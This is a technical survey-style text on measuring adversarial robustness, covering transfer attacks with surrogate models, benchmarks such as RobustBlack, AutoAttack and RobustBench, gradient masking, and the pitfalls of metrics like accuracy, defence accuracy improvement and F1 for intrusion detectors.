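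MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits. This unconditional rate includes digits that the model would have misread anyway. The model's clean accuracy was 94.97%, so if all its original mistakes persisted, the attack caused it to misread about 83.4% of the digits it had read correctly. The two rates are close because the unconditional rate is so high.

The attack worked without an accurate copy of the target. The first surrogate classified only 81% of unaltered digits correctly. A second surrogate, whose training started from 100 digits that the researchers drew with a laptop trackpad, classified only 67% correctly, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

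The same researchers attacked models on Amazon's and Google's services, using 800 queries to train each surrogate. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's 88.94%. An attacker could therefore fool a hosted model without seeing inside it, but these rates are a poor guide to how often transfer attacks work on current systems. The researchers had created all three models for the test. Amazon's was a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, and a change of 0.3 is large, even if people can still read the digits.

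Adversarial training on changes of the same size almost stopped the attack. A model trained this way locally misclassified only 1.31% of the transferred examples. A model with 99% accuracy on unaltered digits would get 1% wrong without any attack, so the attack may have caused hardly any of these errors. When the attackers raised the perturbation budget to 0.4, beyond what the model had trained on, the error rate rose to 10.30%.

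### Unfair comparisons

Transfer rates depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Examples made on one logistic regression fooled the others at least 94% of the time, while the lowest rate between neural networks was 49%. Rates varied much more between different types of model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on a logistic regression, but the neural network misclassified only 0.82% to 11.75% of the examples made on other types.

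Even within that table, some comparisons are unfair. The researchers matched the average size of the change for most types of model but could not for the decision tree, whose examples had changes about a tenth as large. Low transfer from the decision tree may therefore be due to the smaller changes.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that surrogates whose training had stopped early produced adversarial examples that transferred better than those from a surrogate with the target's architecture and training procedure. It also found that treating the matched surrogate as the worst case gives highly misleading estimates of robustness. A defender who tests only with a copy of their own model could therefore underestimate the risk.

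Choosing the surrogate after seeing the results on the target can make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries ten surrogates on 100 images each, and all ten have a true transfer rate of 20%. The standard error of each measured rate is 4 percentage points, so if the evaluator reports only the best surrogate, its measured rate will be about 26% on average. The evaluator should choose the surrogate on one set of images and measure the transfer rate on another.

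Using a fresh set of images solves only part of the problem, because choosing a surrogate by its results on the target takes queries. Inkawhich and colleagues, for example, dropped one of their three surrogates from their largest test because it had done badly earlier, with an average targeted success rate of 2.3%, against 18% and 34% for the other two. An attacker without queries would have had to learn this some other way, perhaps by testing transfer between their own models.

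In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) found that a transfer attack from a randomly chosen surrogate can do far worse than an ordinary black-box attack. They propose using a few preliminary queries to the target to choose the surrogate, which is fair as long as the evaluator counts those queries. They also argue that the success rate alone is not a sound measure of transfer, and they compare attacks by how much they alter the input as well.

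Chance also affects transfer results. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, two surrogates that differed only in their random initial weights gave different results. An improvement measured on a single surrogate could therefore be due to chance. Evaluators can check this by training several copies of the surrogate from different random weights and reporting the spread of results.

### Transfer to defended models: RobustBlack

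A transfer attack can also look strong because the targets are weak or the budget is large. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer and notes how researchers tested each one. The tests for five of them included no defended target. The paper examines how well black-box attacks work under stricter conditions.

They ran 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with no chosen target label, and changed each pixel by at most 4/255. Nine were transfer attacks, which used an undefended surrogate. Two others, BASES and TREMBA, combined transfer with queries, and the last two used queries alone. They attacked two versions of ResNet50, a common image classifier, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Because the architecture was the same, the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the training.

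Eleven of the 13 attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against the undefended model. The Square Attack was the most successful against the defended model, at about 16%.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet50 | Defended ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| LGV (transfer) | 90.1% | 2.9% |
| TREMBA (hybrid) | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| BASES (hybrid) | 81.1% | 2.8% |

LGV trains its surrogate for extra rounds, saves several versions along the way, and crafts examples on all of them. The paper's introduction gives a slightly different fall for LGV, from 87.39% to 2.17%. The 87.39% comes from a later experiment with another surrogate, in which the target with standard adversarial training was the smaller ResNet18, so the two figures may come from different architectures. The matched figures in the table are better evidence and show a fall of about the same size.

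*RobustBlack* defines the success rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. Djilani and colleagues chose this definition so that clean accuracy would affect the results less. It also counts attacks that turn a wrong label into the right one, but these can't have added much where the success rate is 2% or 3%.

More resources helped only some of the attacks. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, TREMBA and the two query-only attacks exceeded 20% success against the defended ResNet50, but the other attacks did not. In another test, apparently at this larger budget, running LGV for five times as many iterations raised its success from 15.2% to 16.4%. Doubling TREMBA's queries raised its success from 32.7% to 37.8%.

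The researchers then attacked nine defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly gradient-based attacks. Models that did better against AutoAttack generally did better against black-box attacks too, although the differences among the best models were small. The Square Attack succeeded on 20.6% of images against the weakest of the nine models and on less than 9% against four of the strongest.

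The clearest exception was a defence that combines a robust model with an ordinary one. It ranked second on the leaderboard, but seven of the black-box attacks succeeded more often against it than against older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples made on undefended surrogates exploit the ordinary model inside it. An operator who chose this defence for its rank would get less protection from transfer attacks than expected.

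#### Robust surrogates

The attackers' surrogates in these tests were undefended, so the low rates could partly reflect a poor match with the defended targets. Djilani and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with a robust surrogate that had the same architecture as the undefended one. For BASES, a hybrid attack that uses several surrogates, they also added a robust Swin-B model.

| Attack and target | Undefended surrogates | With robust surrogates |
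|---|---|---|
| GHOST on undefended ResNet50 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| BASES on undefended ResNet50 | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| GHOST on defended Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| BASES on defended Swin-L | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Robust surrogates lowered attack success against the undefended model by 35 percentage points on average and raised it against defended models by about 6 points. An attacker who knows whether the target is defended can therefore choose a better surrogate.

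The success rate of GHOST, a transfer attack, rises about fifteenfold, but the attack still fails on more than 90% of images. The result for BASES probably overstates the benefit of robustness alone, because its surrogate, Swin-B, and the target, Swin-L, are two sizes of the same architecture, and the same researchers trained both. The GHOST result isolates the effect of robustness better because its surrogate had a different architecture from the target.

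*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarially trained models are vulnerable to examples made on other such models, calling them "surprisingly fragile". But it used a perturbation budget of 16, four times that of *RobustBlack* if both count in steps of 1/255, and it measured the target's accuracy, which also counts mistakes the target made without an attack. Both studies found that matching the surrogate to the target helps the attack. The budget heavily affects how serious the threat looks, and researchers disagree about the right one. Djilani and colleagues follow RobustBench in using 4/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes 16/255 as the common protocol and calls a targeted test at 4/255 an "overly strict stress test".

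Attacks made on a more robust surrogate do not necessarily transfer better. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended models of small colour images by their accuracy under AutoAttack, then used one model from each tenth of the ranking to attack the others. For each of nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. But with only about ten surrogates per attack, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Current evidence better supports using a defended surrogate against a defended target than using the most robust surrogate available.

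### Comparing transfer with a white-box attack

A low transfer rate may mean that the examples transfer badly or that the target is hard to fool by any method. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, faced this problem when they studied fine-tuning, in which a developer takes an existing model and trains it further on new data. An attacker who has the original model can use it as a surrogate. Fine-tuning also made the models more accurate under white-box attack, so the researchers wanted a measure of transfer that took this into account:

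γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

Here a_b is the target's accuracy under the black-box (transfer) attack, and a_w is its accuracy under a white-box attack, which uses the target's own gradients. A value near 0 means the transferred examples reduce accuracy about as much as the white-box attack does, and larger values mean they reduce it less.

The trouble is the denominator. In the table below, the two accuracies are always 20 percentage points apart:

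| a_w | a_b | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 30% | 2 |
| 1% | 21% | 20 |
| 0% | 20% | undefined |

Sampling error makes this worse. If a_w is 1% on a test set of 1,000 inputs, it is based on ten correct answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if a_b were known to be exactly 21%, γ could be anywhere from about 10 to 38.

The researchers tested γ on five pairs of datasets, four of digits and one of small photos. They used FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient and often leaves the model with some accuracy. Stronger white-box attacks often bring an undefended model's accuracy close to zero, so γ would be of little use for the main comparison in *RobustBlack*, between an undefended and a defended model. γ also rises when the evaluator uses a stronger white-box attack, even if the transferred examples stay the same.

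A negative γ means that the transferred examples caused more errors than the white-box attack. This usually points to a weak white-box attack, because an attacker with full access to the target could also have used the surrogate. In the adversarial training experiments of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a model trained on changes of 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of examples made directly on it with a budget of 0.3, but 38.54% of those made on a surrogate. This gives γ = (61.46 − 89.88) / 89.88 = −0.32. The training had made the model's gradients less useful to an attacker without making the model robust to changes of that size.

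An evaluator could instead report how much of the white-box attack's damage the transfer attack achieves:

share of damage = (clean accuracy − a_b) / (clean accuracy − a_w)

With a clean accuracy of 90%, the four rows of the table give 60%, 75%, 78% and 78%, so this measure is stable where γ is not. It becomes unstable when the white-box attack barely lowers accuracy. Both measures require access to the target's gradients, so an outside tester can't compute either. The safest approach is to report a_b, a_w and clean accuracy separately, along with whichever summary the evaluator prefers.

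### Shared data and features in intrusion detection

Researchers who study intrusion detectors often train the surrogate and the target on the same public dataset, with the same features. A real attacker would rarely have the victim's training data and might not know which features the victim's detector uses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, computed a single change that an attacker could apply to all malicious traffic. Their main tests were white-box, but they also crafted the change on each of four detectors and tried it on the others. They report good transfer, but all four detectors were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning on CICIDS2018, with the same features.

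They measure transfer by the false negative rate, which is the share of malicious traffic that the detector misses. This includes traffic it would have missed without the attack.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*, reviewed seven earlier studies of intrusion detectors and concluded that transfer attacks rely too much on such similarities. They propose a Transferability Feasibility Score to measure the problem:

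TFS = w₁ · F + w₂ · A + w₃ · D

The three terms compare the surrogate with the target:

- F is the number of features the two models share, divided by the number that either of them uses.
- A = 1 − ‖Pₛ − Pₜ‖ / ‖Pₜ‖, where Pₛ and Pₜ are lists of the models' settings, such as the number of layers.
- D = 1 / (1 + W), where W is a distance between their training data.

A high score means the models are very similar and the attack is therefore unrealistic. The name suggests the opposite, and even the paper describes its result of 0.52 as a "medium level of feasibility".

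Ennaji and colleagues tested the score on one attack, which they reproduced from an earlier study. The surrogate was a neural network and the target was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Both used the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. The attack made the target miss all of one kind of malicious traffic, in which many machines send floods of requests. The target's overall accuracy fell only from 99% to 87%, so measuring transfer by accuracy would have greatly underestimated the attack.

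The score itself has serious problems. A should lie between 0 and 1 but was −0.61. Its formula subtracts one model's settings from the other's, and a neural network and a random forest have few settings in common. F was given as 1.0, but the paper lists four features for the surrogate and six for the target, so the paper's formula for F gives 4/6, or 0.67.

The weights are also a problem, because the paper sets them by regression to predict attack success and then interprets the score as a measure of realism. The abstract says that TFS and success rates are highly correlated, but a single attack can't establish a correlation or determine three weights.

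The questions behind the score are still useful, but separate answers are more informative than one combined number. Studies of transfer between intrusion detectors should state which features the two models share, whether their training data overlap, and what type of model each is. It would be even better to measure the transfer rate with and without each similarity, for example by training the surrogate on traffic from a different network.

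### Estimating transfer risk from selected surrogates

A defender can't test every surrogate an attacker might use. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose testing a few whose similarity to the target varies as widely as possible. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the internal responses of two networks to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1.

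The defender would choose at least one surrogate with a CKA of about 0.55 or more and at least one with about 0.35 or less. Cox and Bunzel recommend more than two surrogates in total, preferably five or more. The defender would craft adversarial examples on each surrogate, submit them to the target, and use regression to estimate the overall risk.

Cox and Bunzel tested none of this. They took the thresholds from earlier research on convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, in which most similarities were between 0.32 and 0.57. They say defenders should adjust the thresholds for other uses. They don't describe the regression in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and a line fitted to five surrogates would give a very uncertain estimate.

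Varying the surrogates is sensible, since a defender who tested only undefended ones would have missed most of the successful attacks on Swin-L in *RobustBlack*. CKA alone may not identify the surrogates that produce the strongest attacks, because *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* found that a close copy of the target was not the worst case. A defender should therefore also vary how long the surrogates train and whether they are defended.

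Computing CKA requires the target's internal responses, so the method suits a developer testing a model before release, not an outside tester. A single risk estimate depends on how likely attackers are to have each kind of surrogate, which the developer can only guess. The developer should therefore report the transfer rate for every surrogate. Apart from sampling error, the highest rate is a lower bound on the success rate a well-equipped attacker could achieve with the same inputs and budget.

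## Robust accuracy and the scoring of defences

A developer who tests five surrogates learns how well those five attacks work, but a sixth might work better. Every score for a defence has the same limitation. For n test inputs and a perturbation budget ε, the definition of robust accuracy is

robust accuracy = (1/n) · #{x : f(x′) = c(x) for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε}

where #{…} is the number of inputs that meet the condition. An input counts only if the model labels every permitted version of it correctly. The unaltered input is one of those versions, so robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy.

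Nobody can try every version. A small colour image has 3,072 colour values, and if each may rise or fall by up to 8 levels, there are up to 17^3,072 versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Evaluators instead run a set of attacks A and calculate

accuracy under attack = (1/n) · #{x : f(a(x)) = c(x) for every attack a in A}

where a(x) is the altered input that attack a produces. One success proves that the model is not robust on that input. A failure proves nothing, because another attack might find a change that these attacks missed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and adding attacks to the set can only lower it or leave it the same. Many papers call this figure "robust accuracy" too.

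### Average accuracy and the worst case

The formula counts an input as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Some evaluators instead calculate the accuracy under each attack and average the results, which can give a very different answer. In this example, the model labels all four inputs correctly before the attacks:

| Input | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
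| A | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| B | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| C | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| D | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

To measure robust accuracy against several attacks, an evaluator has to take the worst result for each input, then average over the inputs. Suppose three attacks each fool a model on a different quarter of the inputs. Accuracy is 75% under each attack, so reporting either the average or the strongest single attack gives 75%. An attacker who tries all three on each input fools the model on three inputs out of four, which leaves an accuracy of 25%.

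An average also rises when the evaluator adds useless attacks. Two more attacks that never succeed would raise the average here to 85%, while the worst case would stay at 25%.

Worst-case accuracy assumes that the attacker can try more than once. An attacker with a single attempt and no queries can't know which attack will work on which input, so accuracy under the best single attack is a better guide to their chances.

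### DEEPSEC

Ling and colleagues (2019) presented DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. Carlini argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (2019) that its results were badly misleading, partly because it scored defences by their average accuracy. On small colour images, DEEPSEC ranked a defence called NAT first because it had the highest average. Earlier attacks had reduced NAT's accuracy below that of Madry and colleagues' adversarial training under every measure of distance.

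The averages also mixed attacks with different limits, so they measured performance against an attacker who behaves as no real attacker would. Carlini explains that a score of 60% would mean that an attacker who picks a norm at random (L∞ half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5%), then picks one of the attacks for that norm at random, fails 60% of the time.

Another problem was that DEEPSEC crafted its adversarial examples on undefended models, then used them to attack the defended ones. This is a transfer attack without queries, although Ling and colleagues described it as a white-box test. Carlini accepts that the results may be somewhat useful as measurements of transfer.

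Even as transfer rates, some of DEEPSEC's results are hard to compare, because DEEPSEC tested each defence only on examples that had fooled the undefended model. Against one adversarially trained model, an attack called LLC succeeded with 39% of 134 examples, and its iterative version, ILLC, with 16.3% of 1,000. Both attacks started from the same 1,000 images, so ILLC fooled the defended model about three times as often (163 successes to about 52) despite its lower reported rate.

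Carlini also found errors in DEEPSEC's code. Its version of FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, succeeded on 30.4% of handwritten digits, while Carlini's reached 66% on the same model. The attack of Papernot and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time in DEEPSEC and 95% with a standard implementation. Chance can't explain gaps this large. But when Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences between attacks could have been noise.

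An attack on handwritten digits succeeded less often when it could change each pixel by up to 0.6 of its range than when the limit was 0.2. This should have been a warning, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a competent attack can't do worse with it. A budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image a uniform grey. Evaluators can check their own work for this problem, since accuracy that rises with the budget suggests a faulty attack.

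Ling and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply.

### AutoAttack

A common way to avoid these problems is to run the same strong attacks on every model and score the worst case for each input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to tune:

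- APGD, a version of the gradient-based attack PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best image so far;
- a second version of APGD that maximises a different loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that flips the label;
- the Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

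Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers on defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation.

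The table shows the percentage of images that four of these models classified correctly, all tested on small colour images with a budget of about 8/255. One is the adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues. Another is k-Winner-Take-All (k-WTA), which keeps only the strongest responses inside the network and sets the rest to zero. Chan and colleagues and Pang and colleagues each published one of the other two in 2020.

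| Attack | Madry | k-WTA | Chan | Pang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 79.3 | 93.8 | 93.5 |
| APGD, usual loss | 44.8 | 40.0 | 2.1 | 89.5 |
| APGD, alternative loss | 44.3 | 32.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| FAB | 44.8 | 79.3 | 58.1 | 0.0 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 20.4 | 71.4 | 35.8 |
| All four (worst case) | 44.0 | 18.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Originally reported | 47.0 | 52.4 | 15.5 | 31.4 |

The model of Pang and colleagues has an average accuracy of 31% over the four attacks, but it classifies no image correctly under all four. Most of AutoAttack's value comes from this variety among its attacks, since each one fails badly on some model. In Croce and Hein's main results, combining the attacks image by image lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points compared with the best single attack, which is less than the example with four inputs might suggest.

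The Square Attack is the only black-box attack of the four, so it is the only one that a tester without access to gradients could run. By itself, it brought 17 of the 49 models below their originally reported accuracy, including all nine models for handwritten digits. However, a tester who ran only this attack would usually overestimate a model's robust accuracy. For the ten most robust models on small colour images, accuracy under the Square Attack alone was 7 to 10 percentage points higher than under all four attacks. For the model of Chan and colleagues, it was 71 points higher.

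AutoAttack also needs correct code. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 gradient-based attacks. For each attack, they plotted the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget and measured the area between this curve and the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks achieved at each budget. An attack with no gap scores 100%. On small colour images, APGD scored 90.9% with the code from one public library and 26% with the code from another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the choice of loss and the number of restarts. An evaluator who used the weaker version could greatly overestimate a model's robustness, even though the description of the test would be the same.

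### The RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and Hein later helped to create RobustBench, a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, covers more than 120 models. The leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy, which can be lower than AutoAttack's figure if someone has found a stronger attack, and flags models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

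*Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website, has a copy of the top rows of the table from about 2024. The leading model, trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, had a clean accuracy of 93.27% and a robust accuracy of 71.07%. It therefore failed on more than a quarter of images after changes that people would hardly notice. The best model in Croce and Hein's original test had a robust accuracy of 59.5%, and a newer model has probably beaten the 2024 figure since.

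### Certified accuracy

In the example with four inputs, the model labelled input D correctly under all three attacks, but only a proof could rule out a fourth attack that succeeds. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the evaluator can prove that no change within the budget alters the label. Some robust inputs may have no proof, because the methods of proof are imperfect. The three figures therefore come in a fixed order:

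certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very close. One model for handwritten digits in Croce and Hein's test had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy must be between the two, so only 64 of the 10,000 test digits are in doubt. A wide gap is harder to interpret, since either the proof or the attacks could be weak.

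Few models have such tight bounds. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that provable defences could not yet match adversarial training on small colour images with large budgets. An operator may therefore have to choose between a low but guaranteed robust accuracy and a higher one that a future attack could reduce. The guarantee also covers only the stated norm and budget, so a proof for L∞ changes of up to 0.3 doesn't apply to an attacker who repaints ten pixels.

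Formal verification requires the model's parameters. Randomised smoothing needs only the model's labels for many noisy copies of each input, so in principle an outside tester could certify a smoothed version of a black-box model. That certificate would hold only with high probability and would not cover the original, unsmoothed model.

### Gradient masking

A defence can stop gradient-based attacks without making the model robust, by making the gradients useless. This is called gradient masking. It can happen by accident, and one cause is the size of the model's scores.

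The usual loss for an attack is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. If there are two labels and the correct one scores 2 higher, p is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. The gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, which is about 12% here and large enough to guide the attack. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which label wins for any input, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the scores now differ by 200, and 1 − p is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The computer rounds this to zero, so the gradient no longer gives the attack a direction to follow.

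Croce and Hein found this effect in a published model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. APGD with the usual loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, while all four attacks together brought it down to 40.2%. When the researchers divided the model's scores by a constant, an ordinary PGD attack became much more effective. AutoAttack's alternative loss avoids the problem by using a ratio:

loss = −(z_c − z_r) / (z₁ − z₃)

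where z_c is the correct label's score, z_r is the highest score among the other labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio the same. (For the targeted runs, AutoAttack uses a slightly different version.)

A k-WTA network is designed to keep only some of its responses, and a tiny change in the input can alter which ones it keeps. Its output then changes abruptly, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. FAB failed completely on this model, and the best of the three gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 32.3%. The Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 20.4%.

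If a black-box attack beats every white-box one, as here, the evaluator's white-box attacks are too weak, and the true robust accuracy may be much lower than the accuracy measured with them. The defence may still have value. On the digit model with a certified accuracy of 93.32%, the Square Attack also beat every gradient-based attack, reducing accuracy to 93.97%, compared with 94.88% for the best of them. The proof rules out a large overestimate there, and the gradient-based attacks had missed only a few images. The 12-point gap for k-WTA is much more worrying, particularly because k-WTA has no such proof.

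Black-box attacks normally do worse than white-box ones, so a high score against them is weak evidence for a defence. The model of Chan and colleagues kept 71.4% accuracy under the Square Attack and almost none under AutoAttack. Defences that add randomness can score even higher. One such model, published by Wang and colleagues in 2019, had a clean accuracy of 82.4%. It kept 78.6% under a version of the Square Attack adapted to random outputs, but only 45.6% under all the attacks that Croce and Hein ran on it. The strongest of those was a version of APGD that averages 20 gradients at each step to cancel out the randomness. An operator can still use a black-box score to judge how well a model resists that particular attack with that many queries, but not to establish that the model is robust.

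### Defence accuracy improvement

Accuracy under attack depends on the attack as well as the defence, so some researchers compare each defence with an undefended model under the same attack. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021), in *Beware the Black-Box*, define the defence accuracy improvement as

A = D − V

where D is the share of adversarial examples that the defended model handles correctly and V is the share that an undefended ("vanilla") model handles correctly. Both can be measured with label-only access, provided that the tester has a suitable undefended model for comparison.

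Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences published since 2018, mostly at leading conferences. Much as in the attack on MetaMind, their attacker trains a surrogate by querying the defence for labels, but starts with some or all of the defence's own training data. The attacker then runs a gradient-based attack on the surrogate. The researchers tried six such attacks, each with and without a target label, on small colour images and small greyscale pictures of clothing.

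Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points for every attack and dataset tested. The table shows the results for colour images when the attacker held all the training data and used untargeted MIM, the strongest attack on the undefended model. The undefended model classified 25.9% of these examples correctly. The table gives the best version of each defence, and also the smallest version of BUZz.

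| Defence | How it works | Improvement (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8 | Rejects an image unless eight classifiers agree | +66.7 | −17.1 |
| BUZz-2 | The same with two classifiers | +49.3 | −7.7 |
| Odds | Runs a statistical test on noisy copies | +31.9 | −21.4 |
| BaRT-4 | Applies random transformations | +18.4 | −17.7 |
| Feature distillation | Compresses the image | +13.8 | −21.5 |
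| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with neural networks | +8.4 | −4.3 |
| Distribution classifier | Judges the scores for many resized copies | −1.0 | −9.6 |
| Error-correcting codes | Represents each label as a long code | −3.0 | −3.7 |
| ADP | Combines networks trained to differ from one another | −11.2 | +1.5 |
| k-WTA | Keeps only the strongest responses | −12.4 | −5.3 |

Four defences did worse than no defence. Results also varied between datasets. On the clothing images, Odds improved accuracy by only 2.4 points under the same attack, while one version of BaRT improved it by 30.6.

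These figures cover only attacks that use a surrogate model. Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that search by querying the target directly, arguing that a little randomness can stop them. This omission matters because a query-based attack, the Square Attack, was the most successful of the 13 attacks in *RobustBlack* against a defended model.

#### Comparing different attackers

The improvement can rise while the defence gets worse. The full tables in *Beware the Black-Box* show this for BUZz-8 on colour images, under the same attack:

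| Training data the attacker holds | Undefended model (V) | BUZz-8 (D) | Improvement (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 20.0 points |
| 25% | 59.7% | 97.1% | 37.4 points |
| 50% | 42.6% | 94.7% | 52.1 points |
| 75% | 39.2% | 94.2% | 55.0 points |
| 100% | 25.9% | 92.6% | 66.7 points |

With more data, the attacker fools BUZz-8 more often, yet the improvement more than triples because the undefended model's accuracy falls much faster. The improvement also cannot exceed 100% − V. Against the attacker with 1% of the data, BUZz-8 gains 20.0 of a possible 20.7 points, which is nearly perfect but still below the 25 points that Mahmood and colleagues treat as significant. Improvements are therefore comparable only between defences that face the same attack. Reporting V and D along with the difference solves this problem.

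#### The cost in clean accuracy

BUZz-8 handles 92.6% of attacked images correctly but only about 76% of unaltered ones. This is possible because Mahmood and colleagues count a rejected adversarial example as a success and a rejected unaltered image as a mistake. A defence that rejected every image would have the highest possible improvement, 74.1 points in this test, but a clean accuracy of zero. The improvement therefore means very little without the change in clean accuracy.

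Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. If a share s of all inputs are attacks and every mistake is equally costly, the defence reduces the total number of mistakes only when

s > L / (A + L)

where L is the clean accuracy lost. For BUZz-8 this is 17.1 / (66.7 + 17.1), or about 20% of inputs. For BUZz-2 it is about 14%, because it keeps three-quarters of the improvement for less than half the cost. For feature distillation it is 61%. An operator who considers a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake could accept these defences at far lower rates of attack.

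Every defence that gained more than 25 points also lost clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026), which adds undefended models to RobustBench's results for comparison, found that recent robust models come closer to the clean accuracy of undefended models than early ones did. The gap is still substantial, especially on a dataset with 100 classes. RobustBench itself lists only defended models, so it shows their clean accuracy but not how much the defences reduced it.

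### Attacks adapted to the defence

Running the same four attacks on every model makes scores comparable, but a defence may resist those four and still be vulnerable to others. Croce and Hein therefore recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and RobustBench's documentation invites researchers to submit evaluations with attacks designed for a specific defence.

Even a simple adaptation to the defence can make an attack much more successful. Mahmood and colleagues compared their main attack with a version that never queries the defence and trains its surrogate on the dataset's original labels. On the clothing pictures, using the defence's own answers raised the attack's success rate by at least 20 percentage points against seven of the nine defences. The gain was smaller against BaRT, and there was none against BUZz-8, possibly because the attacker can't train on images that the defence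 rejects.

Attackers with full access can adapt much further. Mahmood and colleagues describe earlier white-box work that weakened three of their nine defences by adapting the attack to each. For Odds and the error-correcting codes, the attackers wrote a new loss function to suit the defence. For k-WTA, they ran more steps and averaged gradients to get past the jumps in the network's output. Studies that adapt attacks to particular defences have generally found the originally reported scores too high, often by a wide margin. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. AutoAttack lowered the score of Madry and colleagues' model by only three points, and the most robust models in Croce and Hein's test used variations on the same method.

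## Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 when attacks are rare

Accuracy works well enough as a score for a classifier tested on equal numbers of cats and dogs. An intrusion detector receives almost nothing but harmless traffic, so it can miss most attacks and still be highly accurate. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flows (records of network connections), of which 9,900 are harmless and 100 are malicious. An attacker then alters the malicious flows, while the harmless traffic stays the same:

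| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows flagged (TP) | 90 | 9 |
| Malicious flows missed (FN) | 10 | 91 |
| Harmless flows flagged (FP) | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless flows passed (TN) | 9,801 | 9,801 |

Recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags, falls from 90% to 9%. Accuracy, (TP + TN) divided by the number of flows, falls only from 98.91% to 98.10%. A program that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99%, higher than this detector's even before the attack.

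Real detectors can miss every attack and still have high accuracy. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested detectors for the internal network that connects a car's electronic components. In one set of recordings, 88 of the 58,020 messages were malicious. A neural network raised no false alarms but missed all 88, before the researchers had altered any of them. Its accuracy on this set works out to 99.85%.

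### Precision and F1

Precision is the share of alarms that are real:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

In the example, precision falls from 90 / 189 = 47.6% to 9 / 108 = 8.3% after the attack, because true alarms drop from 90 to 9 while false alarms stay at 99.

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

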